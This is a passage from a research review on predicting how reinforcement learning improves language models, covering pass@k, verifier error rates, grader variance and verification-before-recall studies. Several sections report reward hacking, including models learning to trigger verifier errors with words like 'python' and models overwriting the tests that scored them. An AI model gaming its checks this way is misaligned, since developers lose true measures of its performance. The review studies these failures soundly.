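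Coverage can reconcile most of these results, because the checker can reward combined solutions only if the model already produces some. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) adds that the individual skills matter too, since its models learned to combine remembered facts with facts in the prompt only if they could already use each kind separately. Some disagreement remains, because Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, found that reinforcement learning preserved the depth of combination that supervised training had taught but did not extend it, which conflicts with the longer chains that Yuan and colleagues report.

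### Measuring skills and complete solutions separately

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes that the answer depends on the model's condition before training, which two measurements can describe. "Full-solution support" is how readily the model produces complete correct solutions, estimated by pass@k at the largest affordable k. "Atomic primitive coverage" measures the component skills one at a time, with the right input supplied and the next operation named. Because one missing skill can block the whole solution, the score is the lowest of the success rates:

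primitive coverage = success rate on the weakest required skill

The two measurements give three regimes with different forecasts:

| Regime | Component skills | Complete solutions | Expected effect of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Reliable | Found within the available attempts | Large rise in pass@1, little change at large k |
| Composition-limited | Reliable | Rare or absent | Gains at small and large k if some attempts earn a reward, otherwise none |
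| Acquisition-limited | At least one missing | Rare or absent | Little or nothing until other training supplies the skill |

If a model solves a complete task but fails tests of the skills the task supposedly requires, Qu recommends reading the model's solutions before making any forecast. The model may use a different method, or the skill tests may be faulty.

Qu tested the framework with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Each problem needed two to four operations, including both F and G, and a program checked every intermediate string. Three small models received different supervised training and then identical reinforcement learning, with a reward only for a fully correct solution. The table gives accuracy with one attempt on 150 new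 problems, before and after reinforcement learning, with the results afterwards averaged over three runs:

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
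| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

In the fourth row, all three models performed F and G almost perfectly as separate tasks, yet neither Qwen model gained anything from training. The Qwen models never combined F and G into a full solution during training, so the checker had nothing to reward. A hundred examples that combined the two were enough to change this.

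The program checked answers equally reliably in all 18 cases, but the gains ranged from nothing to 68 points, so knowing how checkable the task was would not have helped a forecaster predict them. Whether the model had solved any of the new problems in 64 attempts per problem predicted improvement much better. All nine models with at least one success improved, while only one of the nine without any did.

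The exception was Gemma with F and G. It solved none of the 150 new problems in 64 attempts each, but its accuracy rose to 47.6%. Qu later found that it had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of those only once, its success rate was about 1 in 20,000. At that rate, it would fail all 9,600 attempts on the new problems more than 60% of the time. Sampling from the training problems would have given a better forecast, since those determine what the checker can reward.

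Luck probably matters when successes are this rare. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, some runs on early checkpoints improved and others didn't, even though they differed only in random seed. The main results leave out the failed runs, so they make early reinforcement learning look more reliable than it was.

The skill measurement did less well. The models in the third row scored 0–1% on G alone because they were trained on it only inside combined examples. The test would have classified G as missing, but these models used it in complete solutions and gained 17 to 39 points. Their pass@64 also rose from 2–9% to 24–55%, so training did more than make already reachable solutions more reliable. Qu accepts that the experiment doesn't show that measuring skills improves on measuring complete solutions alone.

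As in Duan's data, the final level was easier to predict than the gain. Across the 18 cases, the correlation between pass@64 before reinforcement learning and accuracy afterwards works out at 0.91, but the correlation with the gain in accuracy is only 0.32. Gemma with 300 combined examples had the highest pass@64 before reinforcement learning, 98.7%, but its accuracy rose by just 3 points.

### Better predictors than current accuracy

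*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* tested predictors on larger models and real mathematics problems. The researchers gave hundreds of models different supervised training followed by GRPO, then measured their accuracy on seven benchmarks. Across versions of Llama-3-8B with different amounts of supervised training, pass@1 before GRPO had a rank correlation of 0.75 with accuracy afterwards. Pass@64 had a correlation of 0.95, and the model's error in predicting unseen worked solutions was almost as good a predictor, at 0.94.

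When the researchers varied the type of worked solution, for example by using only the shortest or longest ones, using pass@64 raised the correlation from 0.69 to 0.94 for Llama and from 0.70 to 0.98 for the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-NeMo. Pass@k at large k can therefore rank possible starting models very well, even though it badly overestimates a successor's accuracy. It also takes much less compute than the GRPO runs, which took up to five days each.

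Pass@1 was misleading partly because supervised training can raise current accuracy while reducing later gains. Training many times on the same examples, or only on short ones, improved the models quickly but reduced their gains from GRPO. Qwen3-4B models given different amounts of supervised training had very different accuracies before GRPO but nearly the same accuracy after it, so those that started out better gained less.

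The high correlations are again with final accuracy. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* compared gains directly and found that the larger of two models, with four times as many parameters, was more accurate on MATH before and after reinforcement learning but did not gain more. Forecasting improvement from current ability would therefore have overestimated the larger model's gain. Adding 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mainly mathematical text to the smaller model's pre-training produced much larger gains.

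### Which problems will improve

Duan's study, the source of the baselines given earlier, examines gains on individual problems. Eight of its eighteen training runs started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and the other ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Each base model usually made 256 attempts at a problem, and each trained model made 64. The analysis included only problems that the base model had solved at least once, but rarely.

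A weak prediction can mean that the signal is poor or that the gains are mostly random. To separate these explanations, Duan calculated a "noise ceiling", the highest correlation that any signal available beforehand could be expected to reach. The calculation splits the runs into two halves, averages the gain on each problem within each half, and finds the correlation r between the halves. The ceiling for all the runs together is then

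noise ceiling = √(2r / (1 + r))

If r is 0.68, for example, the ceiling is 0.90. For runs with no shared history, Duan found ceilings of 0.89 and 0.90 on the two base models, and the agreement held on competition problems from 2025 and 2026. The average gain is therefore quite predictable in principle, but a single run's gains are much less predictable, because the shared pattern accounted for only 28% and 36% of their variation. Most of the rest was specific to that run.

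This table shows how well each signal available before training correlated with the average gain, on the problems for which a larger model could supply a correct solution:

| Signal | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Probability the base model gives to a correct solution | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Probability it gives to the least likely token in that solution | 0.47 | 0.21 |
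| Larger model's pass rate | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Best combination of all signals | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Noise ceiling on these problems | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Dividing the best correlation by the ceiling and squaring the result gives the share of explainable variation that a signal captures. For the larger model's pass rate, this gives the figures reported earlier, (0.52/0.95)² ≈ 30% and (0.45/0.91)² ≈ 24%. Combining the signals added nothing, so they seem to carry much the same information.

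To compare these signals with an existing run, Duan set aside each run in turn and predicted its gains from a single run with a different history. This gave the correlations of 0.52 and 0.34 mentioned earlier, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for all the signals combined. (These figures are for individual runs, which are noisier than the averages in the table.)

Part of the existing run's advantage came from shared measurement error. Both gains are calculated from the same estimate of the base model's pass rate, so if that estimate is too low, both gains look too large. With separate estimates, the correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28. The best signal from the base model alone reached 0.28 and 0.16, so the existing run still had an advantage, but a smaller one.

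A forecaster can't simply apply results from one base model to another. On problems that both models sometimes solved, the correlation between their average gains was only 0.25. Labels for each problem's topic, number of steps, need for a key insight and similar features accounted for just 2% of the explainable variation on R1-Distill. What a model will learn next seems to depend on details of that model that can't be found in a description of the problem.

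Duan didn't test verification ability, which could still predict some of what remains unpredicted. The likelihood signals come close to measuring recognition, because they record the probability that the base model assigns to a correct solution written by another model. A model may assign a high probability to such a solution before it can reliably produce one.

But verification also requires rejecting incorrect solutions. A model that rates every fluent solution as equally plausible would give high probability to the correct ones, yet have a J of zero. A direct test would show each base model correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, measure its TPR and FPR, and check whether the difference between them improves on the 30% and 24% that existing signals explain. The test should also include problems that the model never solved in 256 attempts, which Duan excluded. Pass rates are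 least useful for predicting later improvement on these problems, and a verification score would add the most there.

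## What verifier errors do to training

The programs and models that judge answers during training make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* reports that on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. J is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. A forecaster wants to know whether a solver trained with the second verifier will end up worse or just take longer to reach the same level.

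### Random errors

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out how verifier errors affect training when they are random, meaning the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer and equally likely to reject any correct one.

Let w be the probability that the model answers a problem wrongly. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 with probability TPR and a wrong answer with probability FPR, so correct answers earn J more on average. GRPO divides this difference by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. If each update is small, the probability of a wrong answer changes at the rate

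dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

where t is training time and η is the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. If the model gets the problem right sometimes but not always, every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction of learning. When J is positive, wrong answers become rarer. When J is zero, accuracy only drifts. When J is negative, correct answers die out.

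J affects how fast the model learns. A model that is right half the time learns half as fast from a verifier that accepts 75% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones as it does from a perfect verifier. But Rad and colleagues conclude that any verifier better than chance should eventually bring the model to the same accuracy. If that is right, a forecaster needs J only to estimate how long training will take.

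To test the theory, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped some of the test results. The table shows the model's accuracy on 594 other problems, averaged over five runs. Accuracy before training was 12.8%.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 points |
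| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 points |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 points |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 points |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 points |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 points |

The gains are nearly proportional to J. Perfect checking added 8 points, so exactly proportional gains would be 5.6 points for a J of 0.7 and 2.4 points for a J of 0.3. The measured gains were close to both.

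The two verifiers with a J of 0.3 differ partly because the strict one rewards few programs, which makes σ small. On a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the equation predicts that the model will at first learn more than twice as fast from the strict verifier as from the lenient one.

All the runs stopped after 1,410 updates, so they don't show whether the models with noisy rewards would have caught up. They also had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, J affects the final accuracy as well as the speed, because the odds of a correct answer in the earlier formula grow by a factor of e^(J/c) instead of e^(1/c). The model that a perfect verifier took from 1% to 60% would reach only 11% with a J of 0.5, however long training lasted.

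Other experiments only partly support the theory. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, close to the 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, even though J was 0.4 on average.

A verifier with a J of zero can seem to work. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why. The model may have seen the test during pre-training, since when given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, while a Llama model completed 3.8%. The gain mostly vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems and in other model families. A forecaster should therefore check how much the same model gains from random rewards before crediting a verifier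 with a gain.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Real verifiers tend to make the same mistakes repeatedly. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error systematic if it depends on some feature of the problem or answer, such as its format or a particular word. A model can learn to produce that feature and so trigger the error, which it can't do with random errors.

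The experiments used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A deliberately faulty verifier supplied the rewards, while an exact checker measured the model's true accuracy. The training runs fell into four categories. An ideal run has essentially no verifier errors. A delayed run falls behind the ideal one but ends nearly as accurate. In a plateau, accuracy improves and then levels off well below the ideal. In a collapse, accuracy falls, often to almost zero.

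The table gives examples for two base models, which started at about 20%:

| Outcome | Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Delayed | Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Delayed | Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Plateau | Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
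| Plateau | Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Collapse | Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Delay isn't always harmless in a run of fixed length. When the verifier rejected a random half of correct answers, OLMo finished at 80.0%.

The two words had such different effects because each came with a different way of answering. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start and then mostly worked through the sum correctly, whereas with "python" they wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output.

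J can't explain the collapse. The verifier that rewarded "python" also accepted every correct answer, so its J could fall to zero but no lower. Rad and colleagues' equation therefore predicts that learning might stall, but accuracy should never fall. But the equation assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to earn a reward.

A made-up example shows what happens when they aren't. Suppose one verifier always rewards answers containing "python" and another always rewards answers containing "Certainly". The model is right about 20% of the time overall and uses the rewarded word in 10% of its answers. Answers with "python" are right 5% of the time, and answers with "Certainly" are right 30% of the time. Both verifiers start with a J of about 0.9, but training pushes the model to use the rewarded word every time. If nothing else changed, accuracy would fall to 5% with "python" and rise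 to 30% with "Certainly". Every answer would then earn the same reward, so learning would stop.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the "conditional advantage", which is the average advantage that answers with a given feature would have under a perfect checker. It is positive if those answers are right more often than usual. The researchers then carried out 51 training runs, each with a verifier that rewarded a different three-word phrase. Four of them show the pattern:

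| Rewarded phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The first two phrases were about equally common before training, so the two verifiers would have made mistakes about equally often. But one run reached 68%, while in the other the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over. "Let me verify" had about the same conditional advantage as "reason step by", but it was rarer, and the model stopped using it before the false rewards could reinforce it.

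A forecaster could measure both quantities before training. But the researchers had chosen the errors themselves, so they knew which phrases to count. With an ordinary verifier, a forecaster would first have to find out which phrases to count.

Starting error rates were misleading in other ways too. A verifier that accepted only near misses that were too high, or only those that were too low, made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted both, but training went worse. Another verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first included nearly all correct answers, but Qwen switched to Chinese and kept improving.

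The effect of verifier errors also depends on the solver. A post-trained version of Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python", so the verifier that had ruined the base models did not harm it. But this model collapsed at most of the tolerances tested when the verifier accepted near misses, an error that had only held the base models back.

### A test suite with real errors

Those errors were artificial, and some were very easy to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examines errors in an existing test suite. MBPP is a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and some wrong programs pass all the tests for a task. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 tasks with either the original tests or the MBPP+ tests, and preregistered the main analysis.

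The model trained with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training than the other model. On new tasks, scored with the extra tests, it was 0.20 points behind, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 points behind. A forecaster who relied on the training reward would have overestimated the model's progress, but the leaky original tests seem to have done the model little harm.

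This result offers limited reassurance because training helped little with either set of tests. Accuracy on new tasks rose by 1.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the benchmark, so a loss of 0.74 points would be a sizeable share of the gain.

Zhang could predict which tasks would reward wrong programs. Before training, the untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang counted how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among the programs that earned rewards in training. On the tasks this audit flagged, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the rest. (Only about half of these failures were real bugs. Many of the others came from problems such as faulty extra tests or time limits.)

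The audit can predict where false rewards will appear, but not how much damage they will do. In this case, their share of all rewards didn't grow during training. It also stayed flat in longer runs with two other models, though the test on one of them could easily have missed a moderate rise. The models were already writing the same kinds of wrong programs before training.

These errors are systematic, since the same wrong program passes every time. But a wrong program that passes the tests for one task is probably useless on the next, so the model had no trick to learn that worked on every problem, as "Certainly" did.

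### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is when a model earns more reward by exploiting a verifier's mistakes instead of getting better at the task. *Checking the Checkers*, which covers 58 studies, describes several cases with verifiers that nobody had deliberately sabotaged. Phrases that typically introduce a line of reasoning easily fooled one judge, and a model trained against it ended up answering "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. Against another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

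Those ten runs used different random seeds, and only half failed. Even a forecaster who knew everything about the solver and the judge could only have estimated the probability of collapse.

The effect of a verifier error can also depend on a model's earlier training. In one study, models could overwrite the tests that scored them. Two of eight learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone, and their true performance levelled off. Six models were first trained on examples, 1.2% of which contained this kind of cheating. Two of them began cheating within 100 updates, and their true performance collapsed. A forecaster who examined only the tests would have missed this difference.

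*Checking the Checkers* concludes that the effect of verifier errors depends mainly on whether a model can find and reproduce them. The error rate matters too, but mostly because it affects how much harm a given type of error does. This fits the evidence well. Rad and colleagues flipped results at random and mostly saw slower learning. Egashira and colleagues planted tricks that worked on every problem and saw plateaus and collapses. Zhang's leaky tests offered no general trick and did little measurable harm.

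The evidence covers a narrow range of models and tasks, though. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Few trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### Accurate graders that teach slowly

Unlike an answer key, a trained grader can give an answer any score. It can therefore rank answers correctly but score them so similarly that the solver learns very slowly.

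Suppose one grader gives four answers scores of 0.9, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.9, while another gives them 0.03, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.03. Accuracy is usually measured by how often a grader puts two answers in the right order, so these two are equally accurate because they rank the answers identically. But the variance of the second grader's scores is 900 times smaller.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that this slows training. They define reward variance as the variance of a grader's scores over the answers that the current model tends to give. The time needed to raise the average score by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

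(reward variance)^(−1/3)

In the example, the minimum time is nearly ten times as long with the second grader, so a solver can improve faster with a less accurate grader, at least for a while.

The researchers tested this by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, to give more helpful answers. They treated one strong grader's scores as the truth and trained five weaker graders to imitate it. They also made a grader with perfect accuracy but low variance by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order. Pythia improved much more slowly with this grader than with less accurate ones.

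After one pass through the training problems, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the solver's true improvement, while accuracy on the solver's own answers correlated at −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of graders, and the squeezed grader was designed to make accuracy look bad, so they don't show that accuracy is generally harmful. With longer training, the solver's true score levelled off sooner under the imperfect graders than under the true scores, and reward hacking could make it fall.

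The effect may be weaker with GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation. That would cancel out a uniform shrinking of the differences between rewards, like the one in the example. Razin and colleagues mainly used an algorithm without this step.

### When accuracy does predict results

Accuracy is still useful for ruling out bad verifiers. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers on 2,000 human-labelled answers to reasoning problems, half of them correct, and gave them the reference answer for each problem. The open model gpt-oss-120b judged 95.9% of the answers correctly and Llama-3.3-70B judged 83.3%. On 1,000 harder cases, where a panel of strong models had disagreed, they scored 87.9% and 54.7%.

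When Yan and colleagues used language models as judges in reinforcement learning on mathematics, more accurate judges tended to produce better solvers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that judges that were at least 92% accurate improved the solver, while those that were at most 81% accurate left it worse than before training.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that any verifier better than chance eventually succeeds. If those accuracies come from the balanced set of 2,000 answers, 81% corresponds to a J of 0.62, and random errors at that level should only have slowed the solver's learning. The weaker judges probably made systematic mistakes that the solver could exploit.

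Among better verifiers, accuracy is a weaker guide to training results. One trained checker, xVerify, was far more accurate than a standard rule-based program, yet using it for rewards improved results by only 0.8 points. Egashira and colleagues cite a study in which language-model verifiers were more accurate than rules on a fixed set of answers but gave worse results in training, because they were easier to exploit.

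### Measuring errors on the successor's answers

A fixed set of answers is a poor test of a verifier because training changes what the solver writes. In the arithmetic experiments, the verifier that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about the 50th update, so its error rate before training was a weak predictor of its error rate for the rest of the run.

Razin and colleagues' graders show how misleading the choice of answers can be. One grader had trained only on the solver's own answers, and another only on answers from an existing dataset:

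| Grader's training data | Accuracy on the solver's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Solver's answers | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Dataset's answers | 58.7% | 76.2% |

Graders like the second one, which did well on the dataset but badly on the solver's own answers, worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking. A benchmark built from the dataset would still rank the second grader well ahead.

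Stronger solvers' mistakes are also harder to catch, as Zhou and colleagues found. Zhang saw a similar pattern with DeepSeek-V4-Pro judging programs. Zhang paired each correct program with a wrong one that had passed the original tests. The judge rated the correct one higher 89% of the time when a small model had written both, but only 62% of the time when DeepSeek-V4-Pro had, compared with 50% by chance. A second strong model did about as badly on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programs, so the programs themselves seem to be hard to judge, whether or not the judge wrote them. Zhang tested only these two strong judges, on one benchmark.

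The successor's answers don't exist yet, so a forecaster has to approximate them. One way that takes little compute is to sample many answers from the current model, keep the ones that the verifier scores highest, and have a more reliable checker examine those. Zhang cites a study in which this kind of selection reproduced the inflated scores of models trained against a judge, without any training. If the wrongly accepted answers share a feature, the forecaster can measure how common it is and whether it usually goes with correct work. For a trained grader, it also makes sense to measure how much its scores vary across the solver's answers.

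A short training run gives more direct evidence, as long as a trusted checker also scores some of the answers. The verifier's TPR and FPR on the solver's answers can then be compared between the start and end of the run. If the FPR rises while the reward keeps rising, the solver has probably found a verifier error to exploit.

The forecaster also needs to know whether the developer will use a trusted checker during the full run. Egashira and colleagues found that when they used one for every tenth update, training that would have plateaued was mostly delayed instead, but they had to use one for every second update to prevent a collapse.

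A short training run can still miss an exploit that appears late. *Checking the Checkers* reviews one study in which a logic checker's rewards began to diverge from true performance at about step 250, and another in which the rewards from a fine-tuned language model judge diverged near step 450.

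## Whether verification skill comes before solving skill

A verification score can predict a later gain only if models learn to check a kind of problem before they learn to solve it. If the two skills improve together, or solving improves first, even an accurate score comes too late to be of much use for prediction.

Verification skill that comes early can be a useful predictor even if it doesn't help cause the later improvement in solving, but it is less dependable. For example, if more training data improves both skills, a developer who changes the data may break the link between them.

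### Recognising a fact before recalling it

The clearest evidence on whether verification comes before solving is in *The Future of Facts*. Researchers trained models on 150 invented facts, which could not have appeared in the models' earlier training data. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The training text contained ten differently worded sentences about each fact. After every epoch, the researchers tested recall by asking each model to name the cure, and verification by asking whether a proposed cure was right. Neither kind of question appeared in training.

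The study used a smaller model (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) from each of four families: Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2. All eight models learned to verify facts before they could recall them. For a while, a model could verify facts well above chance but recall almost none of them. The gap usually closed as recall improved, although in the smaller Phi-4 model it lasted throughout training. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the sentences, could fall steadily the whole time without showing when the gap opened or closed.

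The wrong answers in this test may have been too easy to reject. The paper's appendix describes pairing an invented cure with a real disease such as malaria, and a model could reject that without having learned what the cure treats. Rejecting Hoibalbali as the cure for a different invented disease would be harder, and models might learn to do it later.

Verification also lasted longer than recall. When the researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences, recall of the invented facts collapsed, while verification declined slowly and settled at a higher level. A model that is about to learn a fact therefore looks much like one that has just forgotten it, since both recognise the answer but can't produce it. A forecaster would need scores from an earlier checkpoint to tell them apart.

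Models can also accept outdated answers when verifying. The researchers rewrote the sentences about a fact to give a new answer and continued training. The models then gave the new answer when asked about the fact, but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to verify them. The new sentences did not state that the old answer was wrong. Released models made a similar mistake with weekly music charts, where they were more likely to accept a wrong song if it had held the same position in a neighbouring week.

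### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Outsiders don't know how often a released model has seen a given fact. For the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families, the researchers therefore used real facts that people write about to different degrees. These were closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. The results fell into three regimes:

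1. With very little exposure to a fact, a model can neither verify nor recall it.
2. With more exposure, it can verify the fact but often can't recall it.
3. With a lot of exposure, it can do both, and the gap closes.

Models tended to progress furthest on recent and widely reported facts. They reached the third regime earliest on share prices and never fully reached it on lottery numbers. Basketball scores from around 2013 were in the middle. GPT 5.4 recalled half of them, and it accepted 80% of correct scores and 12% of wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.68.

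The study compares different facts within one model, whereas a forecast compares a model with its successor. A successor trained on more text about 2013 basketball would probably recall more of the scores, but the study doesn't test that.

The paper also reports a wider gap in smaller models. It calculates the gap by subtracting recall from verification accuracy, even though guessing scores about 50% on verification and close to zero on recall. J doesn't have this problem, and the published acceptance and rejection rates are enough to work it out:

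| Model | Facts recalled | Verification accuracy | Reported gap | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 28 points | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 33 points | 0.25 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 39 points | −0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 18 points | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 20 points | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 31 points | 0.34 |

GPT 5.4 nano has the largest reported gap, yet it verifies worse than chance. A forecaster who took the gap as a sign of future progress would expect this model to improve the most, even though it is the least knowledgeable.

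Letting the models reason for longer barely changed how much they recalled. A model that recognises a score apparently can't produce it by reasoning. So verification seems to come before solving here without causing it. Both skills come from training on text about the fact, and recognition needs less of that text.

### Why trivia showed almost no gap

These results seem to conflict with the near-zero gaps that Song and colleagues found on trivia. *The Future of Facts* suggests that those gaps had already closed, because the models had seen the answers often enough to recall them. This can't be the whole explanation, since the largest Qwen-2 model got only 41% of the questions right.

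The two studies also measured different things. Song and colleagues tested whether a model could pick out the correct answers among its own, while in the newer study the researchers supplied the answers to be judged. A model that hardly ever produces the right answer has nothing to pick out. Suppose a model accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. What it gains by selecting among its own answers depends on how often it is already right:

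| Correct before selection | Correct after selection | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.08 points |
| 1% | 8.3% | 7.3 points |
| 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 points |

The verifier is equally good in every row, so the gap that matters for self-training appears and then disappears as recall improves. It appears later than the gap between recognising a fact and recalling it. A model with an average accuracy of 41% can have almost no gap if it nearly always recalls some facts and almost never recalls the others. The model is also probably worse at rejecting its own wrong answers than at rejecting a slightly altered basketball score.

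A model that can recognise a fact but can't produce it can't yet train itself to produce it. If its successor learns the fact, the most likely reason is more training text on the subject.

### Training a model to check its answers

We are more likely to find a causal link in mathematics, because a model that notices a mistake can go back and fix it. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of each of three Qwen2.5 models with GRPO for 1,000 steps on the same problems. They rewarded one copy for solving the problems and the other only for correctly judging whether its own answers were right. They checked these judgments against an answer key, and each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so accepting every answer was no better than guessing.

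The table shows average solving accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, the average length of a solution in tokens, and accuracy at judging solutions from another model before and after training:

| Model size | Trained to | Solving accuracy | Solution length | Judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Solve | 20.2% | 1,604 | 45.6% → 46.0% |
| 1.5 billion | Verify | 21.7% | 1,227 | 45.6% → 62.3% |
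| 3 billion | Solve | 28.5% | 3,273 | 59.8% → 55.2% |
| 3 billion | Verify | 29.5% | 1,936 | 59.8% → 65.7% |
| 7 billion | Solve | 38.9% | 4,458 | 64.5% → 68.8% |
| 7 billion | Verify | 38.4% | 1,152 | 64.5% → 69.5% |

The copies that learned to verify became about as good at solving as the copies that practised solving, and wrote much shorter solutions. Practice at solving mostly didn't make the models better at verifying. The smallest model barely changed, and the middle one got worse.

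The largest model is an exception. Learning to solve improved its judging by 4.4 points, nearly as much as learning to verify did. Verification training also left it well behind on AIME 2025, at 11.7% compared with 18.1%. The effect may therefore be less one-sided in larger models, but the study tested none above 7 billion parameters.

The gains in solving were modest for the smallest model, at least when it voted over many answers. On MATH-500, its vote was correct on 52.2% of problems before training, 54.2% after it learned to solve and 55.2% after it learned to verify.

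A further test helps explain why verification training works. The researchers gave the models partly finished solutions containing deliberate mistakes and asked them to continue. The copy trained to verify recovered from the mistakes far more often than the copy trained to solve, which did only slightly better than the original model.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a more direct intervention that requires no training. Researchers found a pattern in models' internal activity that is associated with noticing errors. Strengthening it raised accuracy in all four models they tested, and weakening it lowered accuracy. The gains were modest, which the researchers suspect is partly because many errors on AIME come from missing knowledge, which better checking can't supply.

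Training a model to check answers can improve its solving, but neither experiment shows that a model which already checks well will gain more from its next round of training. Verification training used the same answer key as the usual training. Checking a mathematical answer also often means solving the problem again, so a model rewarded for correct verdicts may be getting practice at solving. In *CoVerRL* (2026), a small Qwen model that verified without extended reasoning soon produced little more than a bare verdict, and it verified much less accurately than when it could reason.

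Another experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closer to testing that. They trained each model to verify for 400 steps and then to solve for 600. Average accuracy was 21.6%, 29.1% and 38.7% in order of model size, slightly better than solving practice alone in two of the three models. But models trained only to verify for all 1,000 steps did about as well, so verifying first may not have made the later solving practice any more productive. Most of these differences are around a percentage point or less, and the tables don't show how much results vary between repeated runs.

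### The habit of checking

A model can be good at checking when asked to and still never check its work while solving a problem. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues studied the habit of checking with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

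Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B started with similarly low scores. After the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. From the start, Qwen had checked its intermediate results and abandoned approaches that weren't working more often than Llama, which rarely did either.

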